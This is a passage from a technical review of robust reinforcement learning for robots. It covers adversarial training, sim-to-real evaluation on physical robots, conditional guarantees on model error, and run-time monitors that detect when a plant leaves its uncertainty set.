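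After about ten minutes of training, including resets, the arm succeeded almost every time. The results for the Go1 are weaker evidence about model error, because As and colleagues trained its starting policy on a restricted range of speeds to leave room for improvement. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds. People had to reset the robots between attempts and keep them safe, so the method doesn't yet let a machine adapt unattended.

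### Combining caution with learning

An uncertainty set can bound the estimates of an adaptive controller. If the controller that overestimated m by 20 has to keep its estimate between 0.8 and 1.2, its error is at most 0.4, and the correction after the push leaves a deviation of at most 0.008 before the next push. Set-membership learning instead uses data to shrink the set. Both methods require the original set to contain the true model. If a fault moves m to 1.5, the bounded controller cannot learn the right value because its estimate cannot exceed 1.2.

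The training that Hu and colleagues analyse combines the two approaches by minimising the largest loss across simulators, where the loss is measured against the best return achievable on each one. For the fast and slow machine, working fast loses at most 1.33 compared with the better action, if the machine is badly worn, and working slowly loses at most 2.04, if the simulator is right. This criterion therefore chooses the fast action, whereas the worst-case return favours the slow one. It also favours policies that learn, since a policy can keep its loss small on every plant only by finding out which one it has. Hu and colleagues leave open how to compute such a policy efficiently.

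## Adversarial training: evidence from physical robots

Robust value iteration finds the worst next-state distribution for each state and action, which is impractical when the state has dozens of variables and the policy is a neural network. Adversarial training replaces that calculation with a second learner, the adversary, which disturbs the simulated robot and earns reward when the policy does badly. The policy therefore trains against disturbances that target its current weaknesses, whereas domain randomization samples disturbances without regard to the policy.

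### A second learner in place of nature

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues introduced the best-known version, robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in 2017. The policy controls the robot's motors. The adversary applies forces of limited size to the robot, and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. Training has three steps:

1. Hold the adversary fixed, run the simulated robot many times, and adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the return.
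2. Hold the policy fixed, run the robot again, and adjust the adversary's parameters in the direction that lowers the return.
3. Repeat both steps for a set number of rounds.

Pinto and colleagues tested the method in simulation, so their results don't establish whether it helps on hardware.

The objective has the same max-min form as a robust Markov decision process, but it doesn't provide the same guarantee, because a trained adversary may miss the worst disturbance. Suppose the adversary in the scalar example can push the deviation by up to 0.2 per step, and the policy is u = -0.5x. An adversary that has learned only to alternate the direction of its pushes keeps the size of the deviation at 0.13, so the policy earns 0.87 per step. A steady push of the same size drives the deviation to 0.4, and the reward falls to 0.6. A guarantee requires a lower bound on the worst-case return, but the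 return measured against a trained adversary is an upper bound.

Forces also cover different errors than an uncertainty set of kernels does. The scalar plant's error of 0.2x acts like a push of that size, so an adversary limited to pushes of 0.1 covers it only for deviations up to 0.5. But the adversary can push differently at every step, which no fixed parameter error does.

Alternating updates may also never converge. In the example of the robot passing a pillar, the adversary learns to wax whichever side the robot uses, the robot learns to switch sides, and the adversary follows. Choosing a side by coin toss would be the best policy, but two learners that each respond to the other's latest move can cycle around it indefinitely.

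### Swinging up a pendulum against a computed adversary

Lutter, Mannor and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, avoid training a second learner by calculating the worst disturbance from the value function V, which gives the best return from each state x. If a disturbance ξ adds to the state's rate of change and its length is at most α, it does the most harm when it points straight down the slope of V:

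ξ = -α∇V/|∇V|

This lowers V at a rate of α|∇V|, much as a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ lowers the average return by up to Lρ. The policy uses the same gradient to raise V, and the penalty on large actions limits their size. The algorithm, robust fitted value iteration, repeatedly calculates new values under these disturbances and refits a neural network to those values.

The adversary disturbs the state, the action, the observation and the physical parameters, which it can change by up to 15 percent. The formulas for these disturbances require the machine's equations of motion, and the action must enter those equations linearly. The disturbances aren't an exact worst case. A random process varies the size of most of them during training so that the policy doesn't overfit to one, and the formulas for parameter and observation disturbances ignore some of their effect on how strongly an action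 moves the machine.

Lutter and colleagues tested the policies on a cartpole, which is a cart on a track with a hinged pendulum, and a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm with a pendulum at its end. In both cases the controller has to swing the pendulum up and balance it. The comparison included the same algorithm without the adversary and three standard deep reinforcement learning methods, including PPO and SAC, with and without domain randomization. The table gives results for the unmodified machines. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

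| Controller | Cartpole, simulated | Cartpole, physical (success rate) | Furuta, simulated | Furuta, physical (success rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value iteration with adversary | -27.1 | -74.1 (100%) | -41.3 | -278.0 (100%) |
| Fitted value iteration without adversary | -24.2 | -143.7 (73%) | -27.7 | -82.1 (100%) |
| PPO | -39.7 | -183.8 (0%) | -38.2 | -755.3 (60%) |
| PPO with randomization | -44.8 | -143.8 (40%) | -48.5 | -80.6 (100%) |
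| SAC | -24.2 | -144.5 (53%) | -28.1 | -350.8 (100%) |
| SAC with randomization | -24.2 | -296.4 (40%) | -28.1 | -92.3 (100%) |

Lutter and colleagues don't state the number of attempts, but every success rate they report for the physical machines is a multiple of one fifteenth, so there were probably 15 per controller. On that assumption, the cartpole controller succeeded 11 times without the adversary and 15 times with it. If the two controllers were equally reliable, all four failures would fall on the one without the adversary about 5 percent of the time.

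The robust policy did better on the cartpole because it reacted more strongly. The cart's geared drive sticks and has some play. The other policies pushed hard enough to free the cart only after the pendulum had tipped noticeably, so the cart swung back and forth. The robust policy freed it at once. Domain randomization didn't reliably help here, and Lutter and colleagues point out that it varied neither the sticking nor the play.

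On the Furuta pendulum, the robust policy's strong reactions made it perform much worse than a policy trained with the same algorithm but no adversary. While balancing, it switched rapidly between large actions in opposite directions. This chattering was caused by small delays in the control loop, which were not among the adversary's four disturbances, and it accounted for about 90 percent of the policy's action cost.

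The scalar example shows the same effect. On the plant, u = -x removes deviations faster than u = -0.5x. But if the correction arrives one step late, the deviation under u = -x oscillates forever, while under u = -0.5x it still dies out.

Lutter and colleagues argue that chattering alone explains the low reward, and that the robust policy compares well if only the swing-up counts. They describe its swing-up reward as higher than the baselines' in one passage and comparable in another. Either way, leaving out the balancing phase removes the part of the task where the policy transferred worst. The adversary widened the return gap from 54 to 237 on this robot but narrowed it from 120 to 47 on the cartpole.

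The more direct test of robustness changed the mass. Lutter and colleagues attached small weights to the pendulum, or to the opposite side of its pivot to make it behave as if it were lighter. The robust policy's task reward, before subtracting the penalty for its actions, stayed nearly constant on both machines, although the policy failed slightly more often on the cartpole with added weight. *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies* (Lutter, Belousov and colleagues, 2021) reports that the version trained without the adversary failed several swings before succeeding on the Furuta pendulum once the added weight reached 3 grams, an eighth of the pendulum's own mass. The deep reinforcement learning policies trained with randomization also began to fail.

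This is good evidence that the adversary helped against a changed mass, a kind of error included in its training. It is weaker evidence that the adversary works better than domain randomization, because the randomized policies used different learning algorithms that didn't have the equations of motion. Nobody tested fitted value iteration with randomization in place of the adversary. Even when trained without disturbances, fitted value iteration did about as well as the randomized policies on the unmodified machines. Lutter and colleagues suggest this is because it trains on the whole range of possible states. Deep reinforcement learning policies trained from only a narrow range of starting angles transferred poorly.

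The same work also shows how an adversary can stop a policy from learning. A second version of the algorithm trained only on states that the current policy visited, as most deep reinforcement learning does. It failed on the cartpole when the disturbance limits exceeded 30 percent of their full size, and on the Furuta pendulum when they exceeded 10 percent. The policy never balanced the pendulum against the adversary, so acting only lowered its reward, and it learned to do nothing. The version that trained on all states learned the task with the full disturbance limits, but sampling all states isn't feasible for a machine with many joints. A limit on the ratio of harm to disturbance, like the one Lee and Lee use, is meant to prevent this failure to learn.

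In their second paper, Lutter and colleagues call worst-case optimization a "double-edged sword" that can help on one system and cause new problems on another. They add that they had to tune the disturbance limits by hand to keep the policies from becoming too cautious.

### Attacking a quadruped that already walks well

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained an adversary against a finished controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The controller had been part of a winning entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in caves and tunnels. It had already been trained with many random disturbances and rarely failed in the field.

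The adversary could shift the controller's reading of the robot's tilt by up to 3 degrees in either direction and change the commanded speed by up to 0.5 m/s. In simulation it could also push on the feet with up to 15 newtons. Shi and colleagues limited how fast each signal could change, and penalized the adversary's network for reacting sharply to its inputs. Without that penalty, the adversary switched between extreme values, which real sensor errors don't do.

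An adversary trained the usual way, with the policy's reward reversed, never made the robot fall. A fallen robot earned zero, while a robot that kept walking badly collected penalties, so the adversary did better by keeping it upright. The researchers therefore rewarded the adversary for making the robot fall. An engineer who used the policy's reward to plan for the lowest return would have the same problem. The worst kernel in her uncertainty set would be one in which the robot walks badly, and the plan might offer little protection against falls.

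Ordinary tests can miss weaknesses that a trained adversary finds. On a simpler walking controller, Shi and colleagues compared the adversary with four standard push tests that used forces from the same range. The standard tests produced no falls in 1,000 simulated trials, while the adversary made the robot fall every time. The researchers also asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simulated robot with a joystick. Three succeeded within the five-minute limit, and the fastest of them needed 4.0 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for the adversary.

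The physical test used only false tilt readings and speed commands, on flat ground. As in simulation, the real robot lost its balance when the tilt error could reach 3 degrees and kept it when the limit was 2. The operators stopped each attack before the robot hit the ground. Motion-capture measurements showed that the robot's own tilt estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees, so the size of the error is realistic. But in simulation, neither tilt errors alone nor speed commands alone made the robot fall. A real failure of this kind would need both to follow a harmful sequence by accident, and the test doesn't measure how often that happens.

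Shi and colleagues then retrained the controller in simulation, with the adversary replacing random disturbances in 5 percent of runs. They trained new adversaries against the retrained controller, and these failed to topple it in simulation or on the real robot, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the original controller quickly lost its balance, while the retrained one kept it. Retraining reduced accuracy only slightly, raising the average error in following speed commands by at most 0.008 m/s on any of four terrains. The retrained controller avoided the conservatism of a robust plan, perhaps because the other 95 percent of runs still trained it for ordinary walking.

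The retrained controller may still have weaknesses that the failed attacks did not expose. In another simulated experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a controller with pushes from the front and back but not from the side. The first adversary made it fall by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the controller resisted those pushes, but a second adversary made it fall by pushing it to the right. Each adversary tends to settle on a single way of making the robot fall, so retraining removes that weakness and leaves others.

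On hardware, Shi and colleagues also compared only the controller before and after retraining, and they give no number of trials. The retrained controller had both more training and a different kind of training. A second controller, retrained for the same time with only random disturbances, would have separated the two effects. Their comparison with domain randomization was in simulation, where randomized pushes raised the force needed to topple the robot and retraining against an adversary raised it further.

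### Broader comparisons in simulation

Each of these physical tests covers one method on one or two machines. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a much broader comparison, but only in simulation. It compares 20 algorithms, 14 of them robust, under 220 perturbation settings in locomotion, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. Each algorithm trained on the unmodified task in its usual way, including any disturbances that are part of its method. The policies were then fixed and tested under the same changes in physics, sensor readings and actions. Every result averages five training runs with 20 test episodes each.

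These results measure tolerance of changes that Chen and colleagues programmed into a simulator, not transfer to a physical robot. A real robot may differ in ways that none of the 220 settings include.

The robust algorithms scored higher on average at every level of perturbation. Scores are scaled so that two reference returns for each task equal 0 and 100, and they can fall outside that range. Both groups scored lower at the strongest of the four levels than at the mildest. The robust algorithms' lead also shrank, from 10.3 points at the mildest level to a low of 5.1 at the strongest, where the simulated system differed most from the one used in training.

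Algorithms did not always do best on the problems they were designed for. Among methods trained by interaction, SAC with domain randomization performed best both when the physics changed and when actions arrived late, although it is designed only for changes in physics. ATLA-SA performed best when actions were disturbed, although its adversary corrupts sensor readings during training. ATLA-SA also has a memory of past observations, which could help it adapt to a changed robot, so its lead may not come entirely from the adversary. Chen and colleagues note that the quality of the underlying learning algorithm accounts for part of the results.

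Methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings gained much less from robust training. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, offer an explanation for the case where a motor delivers less torque than commanded. The controller then has to send stronger commands than any in the recordings, but these methods usually keep the policy close to the recorded actions, as SPIBB does, which rules those commands out.

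Their remedy is to train on recordings first and then continue in a simulator with disturbed joint torques. They find the disturbances beforehand by searching for those that most harm the initial policy. This avoids the instability of training two learners against each other, but as the policy changes, the fixed disturbances may no longer be the worst ones. On simulated legged robots, policies were most robust when the test disturbances matched those used in training.

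Real machines usually differ from their simulators in several ways at once. Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulated hopping robot and a simulated arm that pushes an object, using combinations of errors taken from earlier work on transfer to real robots. They tested the strongest method trained by interaction and the strongest trained from recordings. Under the combined errors, both scored less than half of what they had on the unmodified tasks, and worse than under any single error. Of the single errors, changed physics lowered scores the most in both tasks. Delay was second for the hopping robot, lowering its score by about two thirds, because a late correction makes it fall. Delay also caused the chattering of the physical Furuta pendulum, so engineers should test for it even when they expect the main error to be in masses or friction.

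Chen and colleagues also tested methods that must keep a safety cost under a limit, among them SPiDR. SPiDR trains a policy in randomized simulators and adds a penalty to the safety cost wherever the simulators' predictions of the next state differ. This makes the policy cautious only where the uncertain parameters affect the outcome, and it requires no second learner. On a simulated Franka arm opening a drawer, SPiDR and ordinary domain randomization both scored 99.6 percent on the task. SPiDR stayed within its budget for joint-limit violations in 84 percent of episodes, while domain randomization never did.

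On a simulated humanoid, the two policies with the highest task scores stayed upright in only about a quarter of runs when their actions arrived late. Only the methods designed for safety under model error, SPiDR in particular, did well on both the task and the safety measure for both robots.

### What a decisive hardware test would need

An experiment to test whether an adversary helps would train four policies with the same learning algorithm, simulator, network and amount of computation. One would train without disturbances, one with random disturbances, one with an adversary and one with both. The random and adversarial disturbances would have to come from the same set, with the same limits, so that only the way of choosing them differed. Each method would also get the same number of tuning runs, all in simulation. Otherwise the adversary might beat randomization only because it had been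 tuned more carefully.

Each method would need several training runs with different random seeds. Fifty trials of one policy measure that policy precisely, but they don't show whether training again with the same method would produce an equally good policy.

Someone other than the developers should choose the physical changes and keep them secret until training ends. Adding mass to a pendulum is a fair test of a method trained on mass errors, but an engineer also wants to know how it handles errors she didn't anticipate. For a legged robot, useful changes would include a payload, worn feet, a low battery, a slippery floor and an extra delay of a few milliseconds, some of them in combination. The trials should run in random order, because motors warm up and batteries drain. If people push the robot by hand, they shouldn't know which policy is running.

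The number of trials needed to compare two methods depends on how much their success rates differ. An experiment needs about 17 trials per method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in success from 50 to 90 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a rise from 80 to 90 percent takes about 200. For rare failures, a robot has to complete about 300 trials without a fall before an engineer can be 95 percent confident that it falls less than 1 percent of the time. Fifteen trials per controller can reveal large effects, like the Furuta pendulum's chattering, but not the smaller differences between two good methods.

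Finally, the results should report both the success rate and the return over the whole task. Both controllers from fitted value iteration succeeded in every attempt on the physical Furuta pendulum, yet one had more than three times the cost of the other. If the adversary improved results only for the disturbances used in training, engineers could use it to guard against errors they already know about. If it also helped with the hidden changes, they would have a reason to prefer it to randomization for machines whose errors they can't list.

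## What a guarantee says when the true error is unknown

Every bound so far has the form "if the model error is at most e, the loss is at most f(e)". The proof establishes f, but analysing the model can't establish that the plant's error is at most e. For example, the small-gain theorem guarantees that the scalar controller u = -0.5x is stable for parameter errors below 0.5. If the plant's error is 0.7, the guarantee is still correct but doesn't apply. An engineer who relies on a bound needs evidence about the plant, and that evidence also depends on assumptions.

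### Counting transitions

If the plant has finitely many states, the engineer can try an action many times in the same state and count where it leads. With probability at least 1 - δ, the observed frequencies are within an L1 distance ε of the true probabilities after

n = (2/ε²) × ln((2^S - 2)/δ)

observations, where S is the number of possible next states. With 10 next states and 95 percent confidence, certifying an error of 0.02 takes about 49,600 samples of one state-action pair, or 17 minutes at 50 decisions a second. At γ = 0.99, the tight simulation lemma still allows that error to cost half the largest return. Certifying an error of 0.002, which lowers the limit to 9 percent, takes 100 times as many samples.

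To certify 1,000 pairs at once, she needs about 84,200 samples of each, which takes 19 days if the plant visits them equally often. The formula assumes that the kernel stays the same during that time. Aljalbout and colleagues list wear and temperature among the effects that simulators usually leave out, and both can change over 19 days of continuous operation.

### Known equations, unknown disturbances

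Counting visits to each state doesn't work when the states are continuous, so the engineer needs an assumption that lets her use data from one state to learn about others. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (Ramani, 2026) assumes that the engineer knows the equations of motion and lacks only the probability distribution of the random disturbances. If the same distribution of gusts acts on a drone everywhere, each recorded gust is evidence about every state.

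The planner uses an uncertainty set centred on the recorded gusts. If the set's radius is large enough to include the true distribution with 95 percent probability, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the policy's real cost is no higher than the planned worst-case cost from every starting state at once. Planning on the recorded gusts alone does not give this guarantee. Ramani constructs an example where, for every sample size, the policy from this method has at least a 25 percent chance of costing more than predicted.

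For a Wasserstein set and a disturbance with m components, where m is at least 3, the number of samples needed grows as the inverse m-th power of the tolerated loss. A gust that exerts a force and a torque on a drone has six components, so halving the tolerated loss takes 64 times as many samples. The formula for the set's radius also contains constants that depend on how likely extreme gusts are, so the engineer must already know something about the distribution she is trying to estimate.

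Suppose she records gusts at one site and flies at another. Ramani's bound on the loss then has two terms. The first shrinks as she records more gusts. The second is the distance between the two sites' gust distributions, multiplied by at least 1/(1 - γ)³ for costs of up to 1 per step. At γ = 0.99 this factor is a million, while the largest possible total discounted cost is 100, so the bound is useless unless the distance is below 0.0001. More recordings from the first site don't reduce this term. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the same problem in sampling-based planners, where more samples do not correct a biased model.

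### Simulation-gap functions

When the equations themselves are in doubt, the engineer can measure how far their predictions are from a more realistic system. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, bounded this difference with a function of state and input, treating the realistic system as deterministic. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, used a neural network for the function. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* allows for random motion. It builds the function in four steps:

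1. Choose sample states so that every state lies within a distance ε of one of them.
2. From each sample state, apply each input from a finite list for one time step, repeat this 1,000 times, and average the results.
3. Fit a function that lies above every difference between these averages and the equations' predictions, with a margin for errors in the averages.
4. Add a Lipschitz constant times ε to cover the states between samples, and a second margin for averaging.

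The method assumes that both systems change smoothly with the state and that the variance of the random motion has a known bound. The paper estimates this bound and the Lipschitz constants from data, and an estimated Lipschitz constant can be too low.

In one test, a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, had to steer around obstacles in the Gazebo simulator. With the older deterministic gap function, 44 of 1,000 runs ended in a collision, compared with none for the new function. The second test used a pendulum in the PyBullet simulator. Neither test used hardware, so the guarantee applies to a physical robot only if the simulator is accurate, and the simulator's true error is still unknown.

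The certified gap for the TurtleBot's position is 0.112 per time step, although the robot can move only 0.01 in that time. According to the fitted function, the averaged differences were about 0.001 or less, so nearly all of the certified gap is margin. (The paper's formula and printed constants give only about 0.022, which is still twice the largest move.) A worst-case planner that assumed an error of 0.112 couldn't steer the robot, because that error could push it back 11 times as far as its wheels could drive it. The paper doesn't explain in detail how its controller used the function.

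Sampling at the stated spacing would need at least 4.9 million sample states, with 441 inputs at each state and 1,000 repeats of each input. At 100 steps a second, a real robot would take almost 700 years to collect this data. The paper reports 8.7 hours of data collection in the simulator, which suggests that the experiment covered only a fraction of the combinations.

The 95.95 percent guarantee also covers only the average path, which can pass cleanly between two pillars even if half of the runs hit one pillar and half hit the other. The proof bounds the probability of error separately for each state and input, but a safe run needs the bound to hold at every state along the way.

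### Sampling the error on real robots

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured model error on hardware. They modelled a quadruped as a unicycle, a point that drives forward and turns, and compared the model's predictions with the robot's motion over tenths of a second. They took the largest difference in N random comparisons as the error bound. With confidence 1 - (1 - ε)^N, a new comparison drawn in the same way exceeds this bound with probability at most ε. With 100 comparisons, ε is about 3 percent at 95 percent confidence.

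This avoids assumptions about smoothness, but it covers only the distribution of states and inputs that the engineer sampled, and a new controller may take the robot outside it. The probability applies only to a single step, so a long run may well exceed the bound at some point, as with the limits of Hewing and colleagues. Akella and colleagues describe the measured bound, which rises as data accumulate, as a lower bound on the true worst-case gap.

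They then checked controllers in simulation by adding an error at every step, drawn independently at random from within the bound. Real errors often persist in one direction, which does more harm, as the steady push did in the adversarial-training example. Still, the controllers that passed worked without further tuning on the quadruped and on the Robotarium's small wheeled robots in randomized obstacle courses.

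### Refuting an uncertainty set

In robust control, model validation tests the uncertainty set itself. The engineer checks whether some combination of model error and disturbance, each within its bound, could have produced the recorded outputs from the recorded inputs. If not, the data refute the set.

Suppose she claims the set from the set-membership example, x' = (1 + θ)x + u + d, with θ between -0.2 and 0.2 and pushes d of size at most 0.02. At x = 1 she applies u = -0.5. A next deviation of 0.75 would refute the claim, because it requires θ + d = 0.25 and the set allows at most 0.22. A next deviation of 0.71 is consistent with the claim, but also with θ = 0.5 and a push of -0.29. The data can't rule out such a large push, since only her assumption limits the size of the pushes. Passing the test therefore never confirms the set, and more data only adds chances to refute it.

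An observation that refutes the uncertainty set doesn't show how to repair it. Suppose that at x = 0.1 the controller u = -0.5x produces a next deviation of 0.11, but the simulator predicts 0.05. Either a push of 0.06 or θ = 0.6 could explain this. If the push is constant, the deviation settles at 0.12. If θ is 0.6, the deviation grows by 10 percent per step without limit. The two explanations predict next deviations of 0.115 and 0.121, which are too close to distinguish when other pushes of up to 0.02 also act on the plant.

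### One step of delay

All of these tests can miss an error that the chosen set doesn't describe. In the scalar simulator, the controller u = -kx with gain k = 1 tolerates parameter errors of up to 1 in either direction, the widest range of any gain. With k = 0.5, it is guaranteed to tolerate errors of only up to 0.5. An engineer who ranks controllers by this range would choose k = 1.

Now suppose each correction arrives one step late, as in the explanation of the Furuta pendulum's chattering, so that

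x' = x - k × (previous x)

If the deviation starts at 1 with no correction in transit, then under k = 1 it repeats the cycle 1, 1, 0, -1, -1, 0 forever. No parameter value makes the loop stable at k = 1. Under k = 0.5 the deviation runs 1, 1, 0.5, 0, -0.25, -0.25, -0.125 and decays to zero, and the loop still tolerates parameter errors of up to 0.5.

| Gain | Parameter error tolerated without delay | One step late | Two steps late | Three steps late |
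|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Oscillates forever | Grows | Grows |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Shrinks 5% per step | Grows | Grows |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Shrinks 29% per step | Shrinks 6% per step | Grows |

Ordinary recordings can fail to reveal the delay. With k = 1, the late correction changes the next deviation by the difference between the present deviation and the previous one. At 50 corrections a second, if the deviation oscillates once a second, this difference is at most 13 percent of the oscillation's size. An engineer who recorded only slow movements could reasonably choose an uncertainty radius of 0.2, and validation on those recordings wouldn't show that it was too small. But the loop with k = 1 oscillates 8.3 times a second, and at that rate the difference reaches 100 percent, the level at which the small-gain theorem stops guaranteeing stability.

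Robust control can represent a delay with an error bound that depends on frequency, but the engineer has to think of the delay or record movements fast enough to reveal it. A random push at every step would excite the fast motion, though on a real machine it would also wear the gears.

### Testing the policy

The engineer can avoid the model and measure the policy's return on the plant. If she scales each episode's return to lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, implies that the average of n independent episodes exceeds the true expected return by more than t with probability at most exp(-2nt²). After 150 episodes she can be 95 percent confident that the true return is no more than 0.1 below the measured average. Reducing that margin to 0.01 takes about 15,000 episodes. For failures, the formula from Akella and colleagues applies again, so after 100 trials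 without a failure she can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most about 3 percent.

These numbers don't depend on how many states the robot has, whether its beams bend or whether its corrections arrive late. The trials test only one policy, however, so a redesigned controller needs new ones. If the engineer tests ten controllers and picks the best, she needs about 265 episodes of each for the same confidence in the winner's score, because one of the ten may have scored well by luck.

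The result also holds only for the test conditions. If the distribution of floors, loads and starting positions in use has a total variation distance of 0.05 from the distribution in the tests, the failure rate could be as high as 8 percent instead of 3. Nobody can measure that distance for conditions that haven't occurred yet, so the result still depends on an unknown error, which is now in how well the tests represent the environment instead of in the model.

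Even an imperfect simulator can reduce the number of physical trials needed to evaluate a policy. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a small number of real trials with many simulated ones. The general idea is to run the same scenarios in both, average the simulated results, and correct that average by the mean difference between the real and simulated outcomes. Suppose the policy succeeds 80 percent of the time, and the simulator predicts the outcome correctly in 95 percent of paired trials, with errors equally often in both directions. The differences then vary less than the outcomes, so the engineer needs only about a third as many real trials for the same precision, if simulated trials are plentiful.

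*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) compares its method with nine others on recorded results from physical robots, including a quadruped and a humanoid. Its performance intervals were on average 51.6 percent narrower, roughly the effect of running four times as many trials. With a deliberately biased simulator, the average reduction was 22.9 percent, but it varied so much that the simulator probably made some intervals wider. The recorded data came without matching simulators, so the paper used synthetic ones, and a real simulator might help more or less.

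### What a conditional guarantee is good for

A conditional guarantee is easy to overinterpret, partly because experiments often replace its constants with convenient ones, as in the tests by Aswani and colleagues and by Koller and colleagues, and in the test of safe policy improvement on the river problem. Those controllers may work well, but the evidence comes from the experiments rather than the theorems. When engineers call a machine "certified", the guarantee may apply only to their model of it.

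A bound can be useful before anyone knows the true error e. An engineer can calculate from the model alone how large the error would have to be before a design fails. In NASA's analysis of the flexible rocket, the H-infinity controller's guarantee depended on knowing the bending frequency to within about 2.3 percent. An engineer can use this result to decide which parameter to measure and how accurately, and to see which of two designs depends on it more.

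The same calculation can help plan a test. For the machine that can work fast or slowly, the robust policy works fast only if the highest plausible chance of a breakdown is below 3.8 percent per step. The engineer needs only evidence that the chance is below 3.8 percent, not a precise estimate, and 78 fast steps without a breakdown would be enough at 95 percent confidence. A machine with a true chance of 2 percent would pass that test only a fifth of the time, so she should plan a longer test that allows a few breakdowns.

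In the delay example, a gain of 1 ranks first by parameter error but last by delay, so a ranking based on one kind of error can be unreliable. An engineer comparing designs should rank them under several kinds of error and trust the ranking more if it stays the same. She should also report the tolerated error and the evidence that the plant is within it, because the guaranteed return depends on that assumption.

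### Run-time monitors

A plant that starts inside the uncertainty set may later leave it. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that check for this while the plant runs. They test the hypothesis that every next-state distribution stays in the set, whatever happened before. The floor on the robust return requires the same condition.

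The monitor works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each next state. Every bet must be fair or unfavourable under all the kernels in the set. The monitor raises an alarm if the money reaches 20 units. If the plant's kernel is in the set, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 5 percent, however long the machine runs.

In their example, an agent moves left or right along a line. The set allows each intended move to succeed with probability 65 to 85 percent. Unmodelled wind from the left makes moves to the right succeed 95 percent of the time and moves to the left 55 percent. When the agent moves right, one valid bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if it fails. Under the set's most favourable kernel, the average multiplier is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the gambler can't expect to gain. If the agent always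 moves right in the wind, the money grows twentyfold in about 67 steps.

Detection time depends on what information the monitor uses. If the agent chooses left 90 percent of the time, a monitor given the wind in advance would need about 130 steps. One that estimates the transition probabilities separately in each cell needs about 2,100 because it has to estimate the same wind again in every cell. A monitor that uses only the model's probability for each outcome needs about 1,200. It fails altogether if the agent moves left and right equally often, because the errors then cancel. The new monitor, given the agent's position, needs about 350.

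Across 835 simulated cases, Kurečka and colleagues compared the monitors on runs in which a reference monitor that knew the true kernel had raised an alarm. Their general version, without position information, failed to raise an alarm within 10,000 steps in 5.0 percent of these runs, compared with 15.8 and 21.5 percent for two older kinds of monitor. All the benchmarks had finitely many states, and none involved a robot. In the slowest benchmark, each step took 6.5 milliseconds to compute, fast enough for a controller that acts 50 times a second but not 500.

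Detection is slow when the plant is only slightly outside the set. Suppose the set allows a walking robot to hit a loose tile on at most 1 percent of steps, and the true rate is 2 percent. Even a monitor that bets optimally needs about 765 steps, so the robot hits about 15 tiles before the alarm. That may be acceptable if the robot only stumbles, but not if the first tile breaks a leg. At a true rate of 5 percent, the alarm comes after about four tiles. An outcome that every kernel in the set rules out triggers the alarm at once. Widening the set makes the robust return safer to rely on, but also lets more changes in the plant go unnoticed.

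*Alignment Monitoring* (2025) estimates how well the model predicts the plant instead of testing a set. It keeps a running confidence interval for the average prediction score, using only three counters. An engineer can watch the interval for gradual deterioration, but she has to decide what score is unacceptable.

Other monitors look for signs of failure without a transition model. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unusual and its policy's actions are uncertain, because either alone can happen in a successful run. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets its alarm threshold by conformal prediction on normal runs, which limits the false alarm rate if conditions stay the same. The paper notes that hardware wear and sensor drift break this condition. *Robot-WATCHDOG*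 (2026) treats its error level as approximate because it leaves out a correction for small samples. Thresholds calibrated only on normal runs do not limit missed failures.

An alarm helps only if the machine has something safer to do. *CoCoNav* (2026), a paper on robot navigation in crowds, points out that the guarantees of existing safety filters depend on the dynamics, the uncertainty model, a safe set of final states and an available fallback. If the engineer verified the fallback with the model that the monitor has just refuted, the alarm casts doubt on that verification too. The scalar machine could switch from a gain of 1 to a gain of 0.5 when its corrections start to arrive late, and would then tolerate up to two steps of delay. But the engineer would need to have checked the lower gain against delay beforehand, because a check against parameter errors alone would have rated it less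 robust than the gain of 1.
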